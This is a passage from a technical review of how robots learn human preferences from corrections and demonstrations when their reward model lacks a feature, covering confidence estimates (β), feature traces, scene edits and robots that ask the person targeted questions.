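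Something similar holds for the Boltzmann model. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward can be any function of the robot's situation, its action and the result, then for any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward that fits it exactly. A robot with such a rich hypothesis space could explain any pattern of behaviour it observed.

Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces, and perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. They propose collecting more data, and more varied data. Each input may fit some objective, but eventually no single objective will fit them all. This happened with the body-avoiding demonstrations when some people ignored the laptop. Variety probably matters more than quantity, because Skalse and Abate's point holds even for unlimited observations of one setting. To tell whether a person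 cares about the laptop or about their own body, the robot needs to see what they do when the laptop is somewhere else.

Most of the theory of misspecified reward learning instead concerns when a wrong model of the person still leads to the right reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a robot using the Boltzmann model will identify the best behaviour as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the robot must also rank all other behaviour correctly, its model can be wrong only about the value of β. A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

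These results are about using one β for all of a person's behaviour, so they don't show that estimating β is pointless. In the coffee mug example, the robot should learn fully from one push and hardly at all from another, which no fixed β allows.

Other errors in the model can be much more harmful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all behaviour the same way. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the world, can lead to an error of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. These are worst cases, and the proofs allow any reward function, so the results may not apply to a robot with three features.

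The theorems do not provide a way to detect a missing feature. Both papers assume that the true reward is among those the robot considers, and that the robot never sees behaviour its model rules out. The errors they describe therefore cause no misfit that β could measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's real one. An algorithm can return such a reward without any sign that something is wrong.

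Other recent work makes similar assumptions. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce, but still assumes that the learner's set of rewards contains the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its results to experts who are slightly mistaken about the task, provided that a nearby reward explains what they do. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their worst cases. They add that the restricted set must still contain the true reward, but a robot with a missing feature does not meet that condition.

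## What a robot can do once it suspects a gap

The scaled update limits the damage when a robot cannot explain a push, but the robot still hasn't learned what the person wanted. Later methods try to fill the gap as well as detect it, and they differ mainly in what the person must provide.

### Hand back control

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a keyboard or joystick, while the robot guesses what they are trying to do and adds its own movements to theirs. If the person is reaching for something the robot doesn't know about, the robot may pull the arm towards something it does know about. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot estimates a separate β for each task it knows and stops helping when all of them are low.

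Each known task has its own cost function, such as the distance to a goal. After t steps, the robot adds the cost of the person's path so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish from there. It then subtracts the cost of the cheapest path from the start. The result is how much the person has wasted if this really is their task, and

β̂ = tk / (2 × wasted cost),

where k is the number of dimensions of each movement. This resembles the formula for pushes, with t included because even a competent person wastes more as time goes on. (In practice, Zurek and colleagues also add a constant to the wasted cost.) The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely task, or all of it if β̂ is below 1.

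Suppose someone has made four moves in a plane, so t is 4 and k is 2. If they have wasted 0.5 on the way to a known goal, β̂ is 8 and the robot supplies seven eighths of the movement. If they have wasted at least 8 whichever known goal they were heading for, β̂ is at most 0.5 and the person has full control.

A robot that relied on the probability of the most likely goal would do the opposite. Zurek and colleagues tested this with an efficient path to a goal the robot didn't know. β̂ stayed low for both known goals, but the probability of one soon rose to 1 because the other fitted even worse. A robot relying on that probability would have taken over completely.

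When every β̂ is below a threshold, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new task, learns a cost function from them with a neural network, and adds it to its list. Eleven people tested this by steering a simulated arm. When the robot knew their goal, they pressed fewer keys and made smaller errors than with no help. When they wanted to reach a goal the robot did not know, or to pour from a cup, they did significantly better than with a standard assistant that kept β at 1, and about as well as with no help. They then gave five demonstrations of each new task. Afterwards, the robot's help made pouring smoother and less work. For the new goal, it reduced key presses but not errors.

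The robot now has another task on its list, but it hasn't isolated a feature that it could use in other tasks. Zurek and colleagues also warn that someone who steers very badly towards a known goal can seem to be doing something new.

### Ask for the missing feature

A robot carrying the coffee on its own cannot hand over the controls, but it can ask the person to teach it the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot does this when β̂ falls below a threshold. The person then gives several feature traces, which are partial motions from where the feature is strongly expressed to where it is not. For example, if the robot had moved too close, the person would place its arm next to their body and move it away until they felt comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and directions.

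A feature trace conveys only what matters, whereas a demonstration must also convey how much it matters compared with everything else. The trace includes positions that a good demonstration would avoid, such as directly above a laptop.

A small neural network learns the feature, φ, from the traces. Its input is a list of 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, and its output is a single number. For two states s and s′, the model says that s has more of the feature with probability

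P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

If the network gives s a value of 1 and s′ a value of 0, the probability is 0.73. If it gives them the same value, the probability is 0.5. Training raises the probability for every pair in which s comes earlier in a trace than s′. A trace of 30 states contains 435 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data.

These pairs only rank states within a trace. The network's values could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0.1 along another, even though both started right above the laptop. So the training also pushes the probability towards 0.5 for any two starting states and any two final states. All the traces then start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one.

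The robot adds the new feature to its cost function with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it could not explain. If the push moved the arm away from the person, the deformed path has a lower value for the new feature, so the standard rule raises that feature's weight. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which is now the new one.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on full demonstrations to learn a reward directly from raw positions. In each of three tasks, both methods had the same known features and lacked one that mattered: closeness to the laptop, distance from the table or closeness to the person. An expert gave up to ten traces or ten demonstrations on a real arm. Feature traces produced a more accurate reward at every amount of data, measured over 10,000 positions within the arm's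 reach. They also led to better motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Each demonstration contained more data, averaging 61 states against 39 for a trace, but the reward learned from demonstrations did not improve steadily as more were added.

Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where twelve people with technical backgrounds dragged a robot arm with a mouse, giving ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. An expert supplied the corrections that set the weights of these new features. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

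The advantage shrank when the robot had more to learn. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The robot usually still did better than deep inverse reinforcement learning when an expert taught the features, but it had no reliable advantage when the people in the simulator taught them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that teaching through a flat screen may be the cause, but errors in several features may also add up when the robot combines them.

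Neither paper solves the problem of telling a missing feature from a clumsy push. Bobu and colleagues reuse the detection step from their earlier work and concentrate on what happens next. After a false alarm, a person might have to give ten traces for a feature the robot already has. Bobu and colleagues also told the people in their study which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot may know they disliked its motion but not how to turn the reason into a trace, especially if the reason is as abstract as comfort.

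### Learn without a fixed list of features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that learns without identifying the missing feature. The robot trains three neural networks to score motions directly and averages their scores. It makes slightly deformed copies of each demonstration or correction, and the networks learn to score the person's version above the copies. The networks can also learn from people's rankings of the robot's motions. The robot gives the networks any features it already knows as extra inputs.

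Mehta and Losey compared their method with Feature Expansive Reward Learning on a real robot arm, with ten simulated people as teachers. The arm had to reach a goal while staying near the table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each method received 20 demonstrations and corrections, and Feature Expansive Reward Learning also received ten feature traces for each missing feature.

When the robot was missing one or both relevant features, Mehta and Losey's method had lower regret than Feature Expansive Reward Learning in all three tasks. When the robot knew all the relevant features, their method did about as well as Feature Expansive Reward Learning on the table task and worse on the other two.

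This seems to contradict Bobu and colleagues' finding that learning features separately worked better than learning a reward from raw positions. But they tested how accurate the reward was across the arm's whole reach, while Mehta and Losey measured regret on the task that the simulated person was teaching. A flexible network can do well near its training data and badly elsewhere. The training input also differed, since Mehta and Losey's network received corrections over repeated attempts and the one in the earlier comparison received only demonstrations. Neither comparison had non-experts teach a real arm with both methods.

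Without a fixed list of features, the robot also gets less warning of a gap, because a low β becomes less likely as the hypothesis space gets richer. It has no named feature to ask the person about either.

### Move the objects instead of the robot

Feature traces can still be ambiguous. When someone drags an arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm also moves away from the cup and perhaps from the edge of the table, and any of these could be what they meant. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, instead have the person watch a virtual robot repeat the same motion and move the objects around it until the motion is acceptable. If the person has moved only the laptop, the cup cannot be the reason they objected to the motion.

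Scene edits can also express preferences that no movement of the robot could. For example, someone may want a cup kept away from a laptop on the same table, but dragging the robot's arm does not change the distance between them.

The network in Feature Expansive Reward Learning takes in the absolute positions of objects and joints. Ngui and colleagues tested it against three new models. One is a relational model, which describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Moving a laptop to the left then gives the model the same input as moving the hand to the right, so it can learn from either. The other two are graph networks, which learn the relations between objects instead of being given them.

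In the main test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When trained on traces that moved the robot, none of the models connected the feature with the laptop. They all gave high values to the area where the laptop and the cup had originally stood. When trained on scene edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned something close to the correct feature. The graph networks marked too wide an area as one to avoid, and the original network still did not connect the feature with the laptop.

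In another test, the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph networks did well, with almost no error for the closed cup. The original network could not learn the difference, because its input did not include whether the cup was open.

Scene edits deliberately create the variety that the earlier study's body-avoiding demonstrations had only by luck. But Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and did no user study, so it is unclear whether other people would make such clean edits. Someone tidying a desk, for example, might move the laptop and the cup together. The relational model also relies on object types and attributes that its designers entered by hand. If people cared about an attribute the designers had left out, the robot would again lack a feature it needed.

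### Ask about a feature that people taught poorly

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations say little about it. People who are concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances, even though they would like the robot to keep away from it. The separate β that Merker and colleagues give each feature can represent this. In terms of costs, their model is

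P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)).

If the β for distance to the laptop is 0, the weight on that feature has no effect on the probability of the person's behaviour. The behaviour then looks the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but wasn't paying attention. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, so the robot asks the person which is true.

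The robot first looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulate people who do and do not attend to each feature and fit the reference curves to the results. Unlike the curves for pushes, these curves need no labelled examples from real people.

Irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about them would waste the person's time. Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. In simulation, they added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the scene. With this filter, the robot still generally learned faster than robots that asked about features at random. But the filter may keep the robot from asking about an unusual preference, since the prompt concerns typical people and tells the model to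 reject unclear cases.

The robot then names the feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives the named feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. It does the reverse for the other features.

Twelve people gave a real Franka arm new demonstrations after one of three prompts: a request with no guidance, the robot performing the motion it had learned so far, or an explanation naming the feature. Merker and colleagues measured the change in the quality of the robot's motions on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst available motion to the best.

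| Prompt | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 4 per cent of the range. Much of it comes from how the robot processed the demonstrations. The robot used the special β values only when it had named a feature, because otherwise it had no basis for assuming what people were attending to. When Merker and colleagues applied the same values to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. When they left the special values out, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017.

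The explanations changed what people did. Nearly everyone who received one said they had emphasised the named feature, while people who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it was getting wrong. But the robot always received the correct feature to name, so the study does not show what happens when it names the wrong one. Participants also heard all four goals of the task before they started, so they did not have to work out what they wanted.

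Asking for more demonstrations requires more work from people who have already had trouble demonstrating the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot show two motions and ask which is better. Before asking, the robot keeps what it has learned about the weights of well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the weights of poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to 0. It then chooses the pair of motions for which it expects the most informative answer. These motions tend to differ in the poorly taught features, because the robot is now most uncertain about those.

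In simulation, this improved the reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions, compared with a standard method in which the robot kept all its beliefs from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when a robot carrying a utensil near a stove had learned little about two features: its distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded what it had correctly learned about that feature and had to relearn it through questions.

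The robot can also tell people which feature to consider when they compare the motions. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The robot again received the correct list of poorly taught features. People found the comparisons easier with an explanation, but one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Simulations suggest that this is a problem, because answers about one feature in isolation do not tell the robot how to balance it against the rest. When only one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but the reward then declined as the questions continued.

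Both methods assume that the feature is already on a list of candidates, so they don't address objective space misspecification itself. If people show a robot how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot has no feature for this, the demonstrations will probably vary in their distance from the laptop, and the robot may ask about the laptop. It can't flag the missing feature because it has no β for it. Merker and colleagues mention that a language model could generate the list of candidates, but in their experiments they use one only to judge features already on the list. A longer list would make a missing feature less likely, but the robot would still need a separate check, such as an overall β, to notice when no candidate explains what people are doing.
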